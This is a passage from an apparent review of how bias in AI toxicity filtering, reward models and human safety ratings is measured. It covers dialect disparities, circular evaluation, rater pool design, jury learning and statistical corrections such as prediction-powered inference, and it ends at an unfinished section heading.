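In Welbl and colleagues' experiment, the strictest filter on the training data raised the model's loss by 0.17 on the web documents that Perspective scored lowest for toxicity and by 0.9 on those it scored highest. The filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The decline probably did not come from repeating a smaller corpus, because training used about 77 million sequences and the strictest filter still left 78 million documents. Annotators noticed little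 change in the model's writing, and their ratings of how grammatical, comprehensible and consistent it was differed by at most 4%.

Training toward low toxicity scores harmed models' performance more on some kinds of text than on others. Welbl and colleagues compared losses on Wikipedia sentences about different groups of people, and on tweets in African American English and White-aligned English (their term for the language of tweets associated with white Americans).

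| Texts compared | Loss before filtering | Larger increase after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Female and male actors | 3.414 and 3.412 | Female actors |
| Hispanic Americans and European Americans | 3.46 and 3.68 | Hispanic Americans |
| African American and White-aligned English | 5.53 and 4.77 | African American English |

Before filtering, the model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group in the test, but filtering worsened its predictions of that text the most. The filter therefore introduced a new disparity. It also widened an existing disparity for African American English, which already made up only 0.07% of C4's documents.

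*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found the same kind of harm with a different model. It tested four methods on a medium-sized GPT-2: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, rejection, and GeDi, which combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller language model trained for the purpose. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. The researchers had already used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from the minority-identity set, so even text that Perspective rated non-toxic became much harder for the model to predict.

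Stronger steering widened the disparity for every technique whose strength Xu and colleagues varied. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. As they turned up GeDi, the ratio climbed to almost 400, though that figure comes from an extreme setting and is a poor guide to a typical product. The widening is what one would expect from the reward formula above, since greater pressure magnifies a fixed error in the score.

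Xu and colleagues also showed crowdworkers pairs of continuations, one from plain GPT-2 and one from a detoxified version, for 50 prompts in each dialect. Detoxification reduced quality more on the African American English prompts. Workers chose GeDi's continuation as more relevant half as often for these prompts as for the others. Welbl and colleagues found almost no loss of quality, but they did not report quality ratings by dialect, and an average over mostly mainstream prompts could hide such a difference.

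Automatic scores can also exaggerate how differently a model treats the two dialects. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the strictly filtered model's toxicity probability, measured with Perspective, was 22% for African American English and 14% for White-aligned English. Human raters did not see this gap. Their average toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. They rated only 100 samples per setting, so a modest difference in either direction remains possible.

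A small change in loss, on the other hand, does not show that a group's texts are safe. Welbl and colleagues proved this for rejection. If the system accepts every possible text of n tokens with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token can rise by at most:

−ln(ε) ÷ n

If a biased classifier led the system to accept only 1% of texts about actresses, the loss on texts of 100 tokens would rise by no more than 4.6 ÷ 100, or 0.046. Texts about actresses would almost disappear from the output, with little change in the loss. A developer who uses rejection therefore has to count the texts the system writes about each group.

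### Circular evaluation

In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) used Perspective both to train a model and to test it, which makes the evaluation circular. They trained GPT-2 Large by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 minus the Perspective score. A reward for a whole passage does not identify which words earned it, so they added a critic, GPT-3.5, that marked the toxic parts of each output and assigned rewards to individual tokens. They trained on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and tested on 10,000 non-toxic ones.

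| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% |
| Trained on the Perspective reward | 0.218 | 4.4% |
| Trained on the Perspective reward and the critic's | 0.133 | 0.7% |

Testing on different prompts guards against memorized answers, but the classifier's errors are the same on both sets. A model that learned to replace insults with polite contempt would get a high reward in training and a low toxicity score in the test. Cao and colleagues hired human raters only to judge the summaries in another experiment, so their detoxification results cannot show how much of the fall from 52.0% to 0.7% a reader would notice.

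Much of the reduction in toxicity is probably real, given that human ratings fell together with Perspective scores in Welbl and colleagues' study. Cao and colleagues' results offer some further support, because training on the critic's rewards alone lowered Perspective's scores more than training on Perspective's reward did. The method allows the critic to be given Perspective's scores but does not require it. If the critic was not given them, the model could hardly have achieved this by exploiting Perspective's particular mistakes. The last step, from 4.4% to 0.7%, is much harder to interpret, because at such low rates the few remaining flags may be mostly errors.

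Training on the toxicity score also affects comparisons between methods. Cao and colleagues' model beat PPLM, GeDi and DExperts on this test, but it was the only one of the four trained directly on the score that decides the ranking.

Evaluation can also be circular when the grader is closely related to the training signal. Surana and colleagues replicated DExperts on the smallest GPT-2 model, using experts trained on comments that Jigsaw had released. They graded the output with Jigsaw's Perspective, without any human ratings. The share of continuations scoring 0.5 or more fell from 4.2% to 0.0%, while the time per continuation rose from 0.2 to 2 seconds.

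Surana and colleagues then tried prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that disparage minorities without using slurs. This time 1.5% of continuations scored 0.5 or more, which they call a "robustness gap". The result is hard to interpret. They give no figure for plain GPT-2 on the same prompts, so DExperts may have removed most of the toxicity or very little of it. They also allowed continuations of 30 tokens instead of 20. And since Perspective often misses implicit hostility, some of the other 98.5% may have contained the implicit hostility that the prompts were designed to elicit.

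Hartmann and colleagues describe a longer loop across the field, in which researchers trained models on labels from Perspective and then used Perspective to score the models. When Perspective has also filtered the corpus, the final scores cannot show what the filter removed, because there is no text to score from a missing dialect or topic.

### Reward models learned from preferences

Chatbot developers often use a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. The model scores replies for general qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so bias against a dialect can affect the scores even without toxicity labels.

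In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They used existing rules to rewrite all the texts in African American Language, their name for African American English. The better reply got the higher score less often on the rewritten texts, by 4 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 points and was statistically significant for 12 models. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal above a reply that revealed the PIN when the question was in mainstream English, but did the reverse when the question lacked the word "is".

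When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 reward models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English than to replies in the user's dialect, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Training a chatbot on such a reward would teach it to answer these users in mainstream English.

It is less certain how much this reflects the dialect itself. Speakers judged that one of the two sets of rewriting rules preserved meaning well, but they rated the naturalness of its output at only 3 out of 5, so a reward model may have penalized awkward sentences. When Mire and colleagues scored texts written by people, nine reward models gave higher scores to African American English, six gave higher scores to mainstream English, and two showed no significant difference. This result does not settle the question either, because the texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models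 do not normally score.

It is also unclear whether a chatbot should reply in the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that used standard English. Lower accuracy in judging replies is a defect regardless of what users want, but a preference for replies in standard English is a defect only if users want something else, which may vary from user to user.

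Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found smaller and less consistent effects. Yang gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard and African American English, each followed by an identical correct answer. Eight of the ten scored the two versions differently on average, but the direction depended on the subject. Problems about algorithms scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored higher in African American English. No effect exceeded a quarter of a standard deviation.

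These results don't contradict those of Mire and colleagues, because Yang varied the dialect of the question, not the reply. The difference matters for training because reinforcement learning usually compares each reply's reward with the expected reward for that prompt. If a reward model takes 0.4 points off every reply to a question in African American English, the deduction cancels out and doesn't affect training, but a deduction applied only to replies in that dialect would not cancel out.

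### Current models

The models that Welbl and Xu and their colleagues detoxified are small and old, but dialect gaps persist in newer ones. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), the most direct recent test of what models write, examined six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. All six had undergone post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers split tweets in African American English into a beginning and an ending, and had another language model translate both into standard English. Even after a beginning in African American English, all six models gave the standard ending a lower perplexity than the African American English one.

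Part of that difference may come from the translation, since machine-written text tends to be easier for language models to predict than tweets. When the researchers instead asked the models to choose between the two endings, the results varied by model. After a beginning in African American English, Phi-4 chose the standard ending 59.9% of the time, but Gemma 3 chose the dialect ending 63.4% of the time.

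The models still had the ability to write the dialect. The researchers computed the average difference between a model's internal activations for the two dialects and added it to the activations as the model wrote. The models then chose the matching ending 18 to 24 percentage points more often, and three native speakers, who did not know which version was which, usually preferred the adjusted continuations. If a filter had removed most of the dialect from the training corpus, this method would presumably have recovered less of the ability.

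None of this shows that detoxification caused the gap. Yang found that nine base models already had a higher loss on African American English before any post-training. The average difference was 0.56, which corresponds to a perplexity about 75% higher. Filtering could have contributed, but so could the scarcity of the dialect on the web. Yang trained no models and says the experiments cannot identify when the disparities arise.

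A direct test would post-train two copies of the same base model, one with the toxicity reward and one without. It would then compare their loss, reply quality and human-judged toxicity on texts by native speakers. None of these 2026 studies did this, so it is still unknown whether current post-training repeats the harm that Welbl and Xu and colleagues measured.

### Different faults, different remedies

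Inherited bias, over-optimization and circular evaluation can all occur in the same project, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

| Fault | Evidence of it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited bias | The classifier gives harmless texts higher scores because of dialect or identity terms | Better labels or a less biased classifier |
| Over-optimization | The score keeps improving but human ratings do not | Stop earlier, or have people label new outputs and retrain the classifier on them |
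| Circular evaluation | The grader is the training classifier or learned from the same labels | Human ratings and a grader trained on other labels |

The mentions of "gay" among Welbl and colleagues' high-scoring texts are a sign of inherited bias, since Perspective was known to score such mentions as toxic before the model was trained. Cao and colleagues' evaluation was circular, but without human ratings there is no way to tell whether their model was also over-optimized. If human raters had found the outputs harmless, that would have answered the objection about the grader, but it would not have shown whether the model could still write about gay people.

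Training less hard, by raising β in the reward formula, is a poor way to correct inherited bias because it weakens the penalties on harmless dialect and on abuse in the same proportion. If the classifier adds 0.1 to a text's score for dialect and 0.8 for a threat, the penalty for dialect is an eighth of the penalty for a threat at any value of β, and only changing the scores can alter that ratio.

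Xu and colleagues suggest either changing how annotators label the data, which costs more, or using training methods that tolerate biased data, which they consider far from perfect. Replacing the classifier with a general language model may not help. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 language models as annotators, and 18 rated speakers of African American English as more toxic.

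## Evaluation by human raters

Researchers who doubt a classifier's labels usually turn to human raters. Welbl and colleagues, for example, used human ratings to find that most of the high toxicity scores left after strong detoxification were false positives. But the result of a human evaluation can also change, even for the same text or pictures, depending on whom researchers recruit, what they ask, how many people judge each item and whether they merge the answers into one label.

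### Whom to recruit

Suppose 30% of the people in group A and 60% of those in group B would call a certain chatbot reply toxic. The expected share of "toxic" answers then depends on the mix of raters:

| Pool | Calculation | Share answering "toxic" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 20% B | 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.60 | 36% | Not toxic |
| 30% A, 70% B | 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.60 | 51% | Toxic |

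The label flips even though no rater has changed their mind. In a large pool, this happens once group B makes up more than two-thirds of the raters.

Raters' beliefs may affect their labels more than their demographics do. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts contained swear words, five were in African American English and five expressed prejudice against Black people. The raters then answered questions about their politics and beliefs. For the prejudiced posts, offensiveness ratings had a correlation of −0.51 with raters' scores on a scale of racist beliefs, so those beliefs account for about a quarter of the variation between raters. Race made less difference, with Black raters giving these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters 3.59. A developer who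 balances rater pools by race alone could therefore still get different labels from different pools.

The results for African American English were much weaker. Raters with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call those posts racist (a correlation of 0.09), and Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found them. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters rated each post. Conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. These results are evidence against the explanation that classifiers penalize the dialect only because too few of their annotators were Black.

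Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with the ratings from the second study. On the prejudiced posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and the researchers call the comparison a pilot, so it does not establish that Perspective's scores match one group's ratings better than the other's.

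### What to ask

Sap and colleagues wanted raters' own perceptions, so they gave them no definition of toxicity. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) instead divided safety into specific questions. The dataset contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. For each of 350 of these conversations, American raters answered 16 questions on topics such as immediate harm, unfair bias, misinformation and taking sides in politics. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe in that rater's judgment.

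This rule gives a political remark the same weight as a dangerous instruction. It also lets mistakes accumulate across questions. If a rater wrongly answers "yes" to each question 1% of the time, independently, they have a 15% chance of rating a safe conversation "unsafe".

The raters were more lenient than the company's own safety experts. The majority of raters disagreed with the expert label on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in the other 4% it was the other way round. The experts write the guidelines for such evaluations, and they may notice dangers that other people miss, such as bad medical advice. They may also apply company rules that most users don't care about. The expert label is therefore the better reference for measuring compliance with the company's policy, while the raters' answers are better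 for measuring what users would consider unsafe.

Changing a question's wording can also shrink or widen the differences between groups. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVE, a similar dataset of 1,000 generated pictures with their prompts. Raters scored the harmfulness of each picture twice on a five-point scale, once for themselves and once for how they thought other people would see it. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55 for personal reactions and 0.52 for other people's reactions. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Raters apparently agree more about how others will react than about how they react themselves.

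### How many ratings per item

Aroyo and colleagues report that most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation. With so few, chance can decide the label. In the example above, five raters drawn from the first pool would produce a majority for "toxic" about 25% of the time, although only 36% of the pool would choose that label. With 101 raters, this would happen less than 1% of the time. For the second pool, where opinion is split 51 to 49, the majority label from even 101 raters is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

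Researchers with a fixed budget have to trade ratings per item against the number of items.

| Study | Raters | Items | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues, first study | 641 | 15 posts | 641 |
| Sap and colleagues, second study | 173 | 571 posts | 6 |
| DICES, American set | 104 | 350 conversations | 104 |
| DICES, American and Indian set | 173 | 990 conversations | 60–70 |
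| DIVE | 637 | 1,000 pictures | About 32 |

How many ratings each reply needs depends on the claim. To estimate how often a chatbot is toxic, it is better to collect a few ratings each on many replies, because replies vary so much. Measuring how a contested reply divides people requires many ratings of that reply. Comparing groups requires even more ratings, because each group needs enough raters of its own. The American DICES set has 23 Black raters, so if about half of them call a conversation unsafe, the standard error of that share is about 10 percentage points.

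### Keeping the answers apart

Disaggregated ratings are human judgments that researchers keep separate by rater or rater group instead of merging them into one label. Their most practical advantage is that later users can recombine them. Suppose 30% of group A and 60% of group B call a reply toxic. In a pool that is half A and half B, 45% of raters call it toxic. If the dataset records who gave which answer, a developer whose users are 80% A and 20% B can reweight the two groups and get 36%. The developer could not calculate that figure from a dataset that contains only the majority label.

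Reweighting matters because the rater pools in these datasets do not resemble any population. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Equal groups make comparisons between groups more precise, but they also give every group the same weight in the overall average, whatever its share of the population.

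In DIVE, group differences were real but small compared with differences between individuals. Agreement among all raters was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Rastogi and colleagues also divided the agreement within each group by that group's agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters and highest, at 1.39, for the youngest Black raters, aged 18 to 27. Even this group was far from having one view. If its agreement with outsiders were 0.24, a ratio of 1.39 would mean agreement of 0.33 among its own members.

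These differences still changed some labels. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary evaluations by repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 pictures that concerned bias, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups would each probably have flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters passed, or about 6%. The share would presumably be lower in a generator's everyday output, because the researchers picked pictures that people were likely to disagree about.

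Rastogi and colleagues also compared their diverse raters with raters trained in safety policy and with two automatic safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. All three often passed pictures about bias that the diverse raters most commonly scored as harmful. The way the pictures were chosen explains part of the gap with the policy raters. Each picture had six earlier judgments, one from the person who had submitted it as unsafe and five from policy raters. The researchers gave priority to even splits, in which the submitter and two policy raters had said "unsafe" and the other three policy raters had said "safe". A majority vote of the policy raters was therefore bound to pass these pictures. The comparison with the two classifiers is fairer, though it also leans toward finding missed harm, because the researchers counted the higher of each rater's two scores.

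### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the evaluator choose explicitly whose ratings should count. A model trained on a large set of toxicity ratings predicts how each individual annotator would rate a new comment. The evaluator then specifies a jury of twelve, for instance six women and six men, a quarter of them Black. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with other annotators who fit and reports the median of the averages.

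For the reply that divides groups A and B, a jury would need at least nine members from B for the expected share of "toxic" answers to exceed one half. The system can search for such tipping points, which its designers call counterfactual juries. A developer who publishes the tipping point with the verdict shows readers how much the result depends on the choice of jury.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries and could analyze 16 of them. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times the representation they had in the original dataset, and the juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 14% of comments. Some of these differences may arise because Gordon and colleagues' model is more accurate, rather than because the mix of jurors changed. When predicting the average rating of ten actual annotators, their model had a mean error of 0.27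 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

The experiment also gives the clearest evidence that members of the same demographic group rate differently. A standard classifier's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding each annotator's demographic groups and politics reduced the error to 0.81. Also letting the model learn about each individual annotator reduced it to 0.61, a drop more than twice as large. Describing a juror only as "a Black woman" therefore leaves out much of what would help predict her ratings.

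The name "jury" is also an overstatement. The jurors never see the comment or talk to one another, and a model predicts their votes with an error that is still considerable. A company that chooses its own jury can choose a lenient one. Under majority voting, the dataset's makeup determined the outcome without anyone deciding it. Jury learning is more open, but it doesn't establish which jury is right.

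Johnson (2026) argues in *Measuring the Machine* that evaluations of generative AI should report the distribution of raters' judgments instead of a single verdict. This is sound advice for describing a model, since "36% of this pool found the reply toxic" contains more information than "not toxic". But a developer who has to block a reply or let it through still needs a rule for turning the distribution into a decision.

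### When more than one answer is reasonable

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies rating indeterminacy, which occurs when a single rater considers several answers reasonable, perhaps because the instructions are vague or context is missing. Most rating tasks force such a rater to pick one answer, and people and language models may resolve the same doubt in opposite directions.

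An invented example shows how this can mislead a developer choosing between two automated judges. Human raters and both judges must label each of 100 replies "toxic" or "not toxic".

| Replies | Answers that people find reasonable | People's forced choice | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Only "not toxic" | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| 30 | Both | Not toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |
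| 10 | Only "toxic" | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| 10 | Only "toxic" | Toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |

Judge Y agrees with people on 90 of 100 replies and Judge X on 70, so the developer would normally choose Y. Suppose people and judges can instead list every answer that seems reasonable. For the 30 doubtful replies, Judge X then gives the same answers as people, while Judge Y gives only "not toxic". If the developer wants to block every reply that could reasonably count as toxic, X makes the right decision on all 100 replies and Y on 60.

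Guerdan and colleagues found reversals of this kind with eight commercial language models and 11 rating tasks. When the models judged the toxicity of online comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked second to last. Mistral Small ranked first when measured against the full sets of reasonable answers, and Claude's decisions matched people's 30% less well than Mistral Small's. The conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers nine models and reports a largest loss of 31%.

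The human data in this comparison are partly hypothetical because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers had to assume how often a person who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", and they varied that probability over the range they had measured in the language models. The experiment shows that rankings can reverse under plausible assumptions, but it does not show that Mistral Small was the better judge. Newer models have replaced both, but the problem does not depend on the judge's capability, because a forced choice hides the same information whoever makes it.

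The cheapest remedy is to tell raters what to do when in doubt, for instance by adding a "maybe" option for replies that could reasonably be judged either way. The "unsure" option in DICES and DIVE differs somewhat from this. DIVE offered it to raters who lacked the background to judge a picture or could not see it clearly, whereas a rater can be certain that a reply is open to two readings. Where a "maybe" option is impractical, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, though this takes more effort and may cost more.

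### Error and honest disagreement

Some disagreement arises because raters misread, click the wrong button or rush. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 American raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Identical labels are an ambiguous sign, since a person with a very high tolerance for offensive speech might honestly find every conversation safe.

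The filter also changed the makeup of the pool, removing 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latino raters. This improved the remaining ratings if all the removed raters were careless, but if some were sincere, it shifted whose views the dataset contains. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from noise.

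Other disagreements arise because some raters lack relevant knowledge. A rater who does not know that a community has reclaimed a slur may rate a friendly post as toxic, and might change the rating after an explanation. In such cases, knowing the dialect is a qualification for the task, like being able to read the language.

When attentive, informed raters still disagree, whether one of them is wrong depends on the construct. Wallach and colleagues count likening a social group to animals as a sign of demeaning text. Under that definition, a rater who denies that a post makes such a comparison when it plainly does is wrong, whatever the rater believes about the group. If the construct is instead whether American adults find the post offensive, a racist rater who answers "no" has reported one American adult's view, and removing the answer would bias the result. The raters in Sap and colleagues'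 study were answering the second kind of question, so their ratings would be poor reference labels for whether a text is demeaning under Wallach and colleagues' definition.

Researchers can explain many disagreements by going back to the raters. Raters who answered carelessly should change their answer when they see the item again, and those who lacked knowledge should change it after an explanation. Raters who answered from conviction should keep their answer in both cases. Written reasons also help, and DIVE includes 5,372 free-text comments from its raters. But if the developer asked only whether a text is "toxic", without defining the term, nobody can tell which of the remaining disagreements are mistakes.

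### Judging pictures without fixed categories

For generated pictures, the simplest human evaluation is to have people count the women or the members of each racial group. Raters see only appearance, but a generated person has no other attributes to judge. However, the list of categories limits raters as much as it limits a classifier. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers and found only six that covered more than two genders.

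Similarity judgments avoid the list. Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized People Diversity*, showed annotators three pictures at a time and asked which person was the most different. They used the answers to build PATHS, a space in which pictures of people who look alike to the annotators lie close together. It takes three steps:

1. An existing image-and-text model describes each picture with 1,408 numbers. The researchers feed it phrases such as "Buddhist doctor", find the 12 directions in which these phrases differ most, and keep only those.
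2. They add places to the phrases, as in "bride at the beach", and remove the direction that reflects the background.
3. They adjust the remaining space to fit the annotators' choices for 30,000 sets of three pictures.

The second step only partly removes differences unrelated to the person, such as whether a picture was taken indoors or outdoors. After this step, a simple test could still detect such differences with a score of 80%, where 50% is chance, compared with 91% for differences between people. Two people may therefore still be far apart in the space partly because one was photographed indoors and the other outdoors.

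In 100 sets of three otherwise similar pictures, one person differed from the other two in gender expression and another in skin tone. The annotators' consensus picked the person with the different gender expression in 81 sets and the one with the different skin tone in 11. A hijab stood out even more than skin tone in the few sets that included one. Many indexes count gender and skin tone equally, which does not match what these annotators noticed. But the differences people notice are not necessarily the ones a developer should promote. If a score were based on such judgments, a generator could raise it by varying clothing while still producing very few pictures of dark-skinned people.

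Srinivasan and colleagues then tested the space with direct ratings of diversity. They used different methods to select nine pictures from 100 image search results, and asked annotators whether each selection was more, equally or less diverse than the nine most relevant pictures. The table gives the percentage of "more" answers minus the percentage of "less" answers.

| Method of selection | Search results for occupations | Search results that were mostly close-ups of people |
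|---|---|---|
| PATHS | +57 | +54 |
| Classifiers for skin tone and gender expression | +31 | +42 |
| The original 1,408 numbers | −31 | +56 |

For the occupation results, which include clip art and pictures with hardly any people, selecting with the original numbers favored variety in style and scenery and made the people less diverse. Of the three methods, only PATHS did well on both collections. This is good evidence against relying on two attributes, but Srinivasan and colleagues tested search results, so the method may work differently on generated pictures. Also, only eight annotators, in Brazil, India, Ghana and the Philippines, did all the rating for the study. Their ratings were used both to shape the space and to grade it, so the human evaluation is circular.

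Neither kind of judgment measures what share of the images shows each group. A rater can find one set of nine pictures more diverse than another even if it includes no one from a particular group, and the rating doesn't record how much more diverse the set is or in what respect. Such ratings can show developers whether people notice an improvement, but not whether a generator has met a target distribution.

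Reference clusters are a compromise between labels and free judgment. In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni and colleagues generated portraits from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, grouped them by visual similarity, and matched each picture of a worker to the group it most resembled. If most pictures of chief executives match a cluster whose portraits came mainly from prompts for white men, that shows a lack of variety without assigning a gender or race to any single picture. But the names of the clusters still come from the prompts. If the generator stereotypes an ethnic group, that group's cluster will contain the stereotype, and pictures of ordinary-looking workers from the group may resemble another cluster more. The method also uses a model rather than people to measure similarity. Wan and colleagues note that *Stable Bias* also detected gender with a model that answers questions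 about pictures, so it still relied partly on labels.

All these designs measure something the researchers had in mind beforehand. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo et al., 2025) describes a tool for finding biases that nobody has listed yet. A user names two groups, such as women and men, looks through 50 generated pictures of each, and types in anything that seems to differ, such as smiling. CLIP quickly estimates the difference, and the user can check the estimate against the pictures. In four case studies, experts in AI and ethics found biases that earlier research had not described. The user decides whether a difference is a bias, so the tool is useful for generating hypotheses, but a few experts' impressions don't show how common a problem is.

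### Cost and harm to raters

DIVE shows roughly what careful human evaluation costs. Each rater received $22.50 for about 50 pictures, or 45 cents per rating, and took 37 minutes on average. The 637 raters were paid about $14,300 in total for nearly 400 hours of work. A company can easily afford this once, but repeating it for 50 successive versions of a generator would cost over $700,000. Human raters would also be too slow for a training method that needs labels for every batch of pictures.

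The work can also hurt raters, because they have to look at the material that the evaluation is meant to keep from others. Rastogi and colleagues showed raters the prompt first, then let them choose whether to view the picture or skip it. They also encouraged breaks and pointed raters to sources of psychological support. Letting raters skip pictures protects them, but the ratings that remain may understate the harm, since those who skip a picture are probably the ones it would disturb most. A representative evaluation also requires recruiting more people from the groups that abusive content targets, which exposes them to more of it.

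Language models could spare people much of this if they predicted human ratings well. *SimBench* (2025) tests how well they simulate people's answers, and its sources include the larger DICES set. Rastogi and colleagues tried a small open model with four billion parameters on DIVE, and its ratings had almost no correlation with people's (0.02). Telling the model which gender, age group and ethnicity to represent raised the correlation to 0.23, which is still low, and adding examples did not help. Stronger models would probably do better, but a developer can check this only by comparing their ratings with people's ratings of the same kind of material.

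## Correcting automated labels with a human sample

When a classifier labels every output, developers can have people rate a small random sample and use those ratings to estimate and correct the error in the classifier's count. Survey statisticians have long made corrections of this kind. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) adapted them to machine-learning predictions and extended them from averages to medians and regressions.

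To estimate the share of women in generated images, count each "woman" label as 1 and each "man" label as 0:

estimate = classifier's average over the unrated images + average of (human label − classifier label) over the rated images

Suppose a classifier labels 50% of 10,000 images as women. People then rate 400 others from the same generator, half of which the classifier also labels as women. They change 20 of its labels (5%) from man to woman and 8 (2%) from woman to man. The estimate is 50 + 5 − 2, or 53%. Its 95% margin is:

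margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ 400 + variance of the classifier's labels ÷ 10,000)

The variance of the differences is 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03², or about 0.069, and the variance of the classifier's labels is 0.25.

| Labels used | Estimated share of women | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 50% | 1.0 points |
| 400 human ratings only | 53% | 4.9 points |
| Both | 53% | 2.8 points |

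The classifier alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval does not contain 53%. Combining the two sources helps because the differences are 0 for most images and so vary much less than the human labels. Without the classifier, the developer would need about 1,260 human ratings to get the same margin. This method requires only the net difference, whereas CLEAM requires the classifier's error rates for women and for men.

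### When the classifier adds little

The correction can also make an estimate less precise. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies are toxic, and a classifier misses half of them and wrongly flags another 2% of all replies. It labels 97% of replies correctly, but its errors vary more than the human labels do. With 400 human-rated replies and 10,000 unrated ones, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points with the correction and 1.4 with the human ratings alone.

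*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the classifier's labels by a weight chosen from the data. A weight of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 leaves the classifier out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the classifier is biased. In the chatbot example, the best weight is about 0.3, which reduces the margin to 1.3 points. The 10,000 automated labels therefore add very little to the 400 human ones.

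Dell and Rambachan (2026) say in *The Measurement Revolution?* that a couple of hundred careful human labels are often enough for a reasonably accurate yes-or-no classifier. This fits the image example better than the chatbot one, because when toxicity is rare, even a margin of 1.3 points is large compared with the 2% being measured.

### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method for regressions, such as one that tests whether a chatbot's toxicity depends on the user's dialect. It also allows some outputs a higher chance of being rated than others, as long as the researcher knows each chance and none is zero. Before running the regression, the researcher replaces each label with a corrected value:

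corrected value = prediction + (R ÷ π) × (human label − prediction)

R is 1 if people rated the output and 0 if they did not, and π is the output's chance of being rated. If people rate 100 of 10,000 replies at random, π is 0.01, so each prediction error they find is multiplied by 100 to represent errors in the unrated replies. If people rate a reply harmless (0) and its prediction was 0.9, its corrected value is 0.9 + 100 × (0 − 0.9), or −89.1. This value is meaningless for the reply itself, but averages and regressions over many such values give the right results. Dell and Rambachan show that a correction of this form reduces to the prediction-powered estimate for a plain average and a simple random sample.

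Egami and colleagues tested the method on 500 texts with known toxicity labels, using 100 of the labels at a time. The language model Flan-UL2 agreed with only 56.6% of the labels. The uncorrected estimate of the share of toxic texts was off by 34.8 percentage points, and its 95% interval never contained the true share. The correction removed the bias, and the interval then contained the true share 94.8% of the time. But the typical error was 4.9 points, hardly better than the 5.0 points from the human labels alone. On a misinformation dataset, where the model was 77.6% accurate, the correction lowered the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3 points. So the method can remove bias from even a very poor classifier, but it saves human work only if the classifier is fairly good.

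### Which outputs people should rate

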